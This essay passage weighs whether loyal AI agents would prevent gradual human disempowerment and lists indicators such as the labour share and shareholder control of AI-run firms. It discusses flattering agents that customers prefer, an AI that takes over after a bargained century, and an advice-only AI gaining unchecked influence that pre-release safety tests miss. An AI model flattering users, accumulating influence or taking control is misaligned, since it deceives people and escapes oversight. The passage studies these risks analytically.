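Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that understand the person they represent, tell them the truth and work only for them. But they deny that making each AI system do what its designers intend would prevent people from losing influence over the economy. The essay finds their scenario unconvincing if AI systems are well aligned.

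Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In the comments, Kulveit says that his argument works for AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He agrees that it fails for AI that pursues what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. The essay's reply is that gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than power-seeking AI even if AI were aligned only in the first, weaker sense. So the question is whether people with fairly loyal agents could still lose influence, and there are several ways they might.

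*Institutions would have agents too.* A ministry's AI system would presumably serve the ministry. If it served the minister personally, the minister could use a public office for private ends, and citizens would object. But if it serves the institution, the minister may approve decisions that nobody really made. The essay raises the questions of why the minister wouldn't notice and change the system's goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't protect the state's people. Those questions are fair if the state's goals are clear, but real ministries often have conflicting goals, usually including a larger budget.

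Good advice doesn't help people who ignore it, and political leaders regularly choose bad advisers even though they can already get excellent advice. Companies might also find that customers prefer an agent that flatters them, as Maya's tutoring company did. The essay tries to make the best case against itself by developing this possibility into a story in which truthful AI embarrasses its makers, who gradually stop offering it on awkward subjects.

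*People might choose to give up power*, even if no adviser lies to them. One co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagines a bargain that an ambitious person could knowingly accept, in which the person is rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over and does as it likes. If enough rivals accept such deals, others may have to follow to keep up.

*Loyalty is hard to check over time.* *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI system that can only give advice. The system gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how soon that happens. A safety test before release might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm. But after two years of good answers, the user may follow the next one without thinking, so the same answer could do more harm than it could have at the time of the test.

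Agreement among the powerful is the best protection against most of these. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that agreement would be easy because a few leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation. The paper also gives the opposing case, in which about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of people would have to agree. Using AI to build trust is also difficult, according to the paper, because one country's AI system can't confirm that another country's system will keep a promise without inspecting its training data and code. The second country won't allow that, since the inspector might pass on what it learns.

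On balance, loyal agents would help a great deal, and they would make it much less plausible that everyone could lose power without noticing. They would do less for people who have nothing to bargain with. An agent can warn a poor man that a new law will ruin him, but it may not be able to do anything about it.

### Signs that would settle the argument

The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, is the obvious number to watch. *Modeling ghost GDP macro financial risk and diversified portfolios* puts it at 54.1% of US nonfarm output in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This fits the claim about wages but is weak evidence for it, because the share had been falling since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work. The labour share also doesn't show who receives the rest of the output.

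Measures of how much people use AI have a similar fault. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if AI wrote everyone's code, programmers might be more powerful than ever or might have lost control of their work. The essay recommends also interviewing the people involved. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website, gathers indicators for the economy, culture and society, and many of them have the same fault.

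For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index with four parts: how much people still produce, how much they control what gets shown, how much time they spend with each other instead of with AI, and how varied AI-made culture is compared with what people made before. An editor counts as human control only if they have the authority to overrule the algorithm and do so often enough. This rule excludes editors who approve everything, but it also excludes editors who rarely overrule the algorithm because its choices are very good. A company could also satisfy the rule by having someone overrule trivial choices.

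*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people actually use AI models. It distinguishes disempowerment from deference, since taking an expert's advice can be sensible. It also suggests that disempowerment might start with teams of people and AI assistants rather than with AI agents working alone. If such teams outcompete people who work unaided, but the people in them have stopped applying their own values, important work could drift away from what people care about. Employment figures wouldn't show this drift, because every job would still have a person in it.

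Better evidence would come from watching what happens to power when people stop being useful:

| What to watch | Evidence that people are losing influence | Evidence that they are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Income that no longer goes to wages | It stays inside automated companies, which reinvest it indefinitely | Dividends and public payments bring it to most people |
| Companies run by AI | Shareholders vote for a change and nothing happens | Shareholders replace the AI manager and the company changes course |
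| States that live on AI revenue | They cut services and ignore elections | Services improve and unpopular governments still lose office |
| Land, energy and water | Households use less each year because companies outbid them | Households can afford as much as before, or more |
| Laws on AI property | Agents gain the right to own assets for themselves | Every asset has a human owner whom a court can find |

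Most of these tests can't be run until AI does much more of the work. A long halt in AI progress would also count against the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress, although a war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt it. This criticism is fair for any prediction with dates. An interruption would give people time, but it wouldn't change what happens if progress resumes.

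It also matters whether people could take their influence back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at a given moment from losing it for good, and counts only the second as permanent disempowerment. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations record how many people belong to the groups that can actually decide things, and test whether people could resume making the decisions if they had to. For example, a city might have its engineers run the water supply without AI for a week each year. If they managed it easily, the city could reasonably let AI run the supply for the rest of the year. Otherwise, the city would discover the problem while some people still remembered how to do the work.
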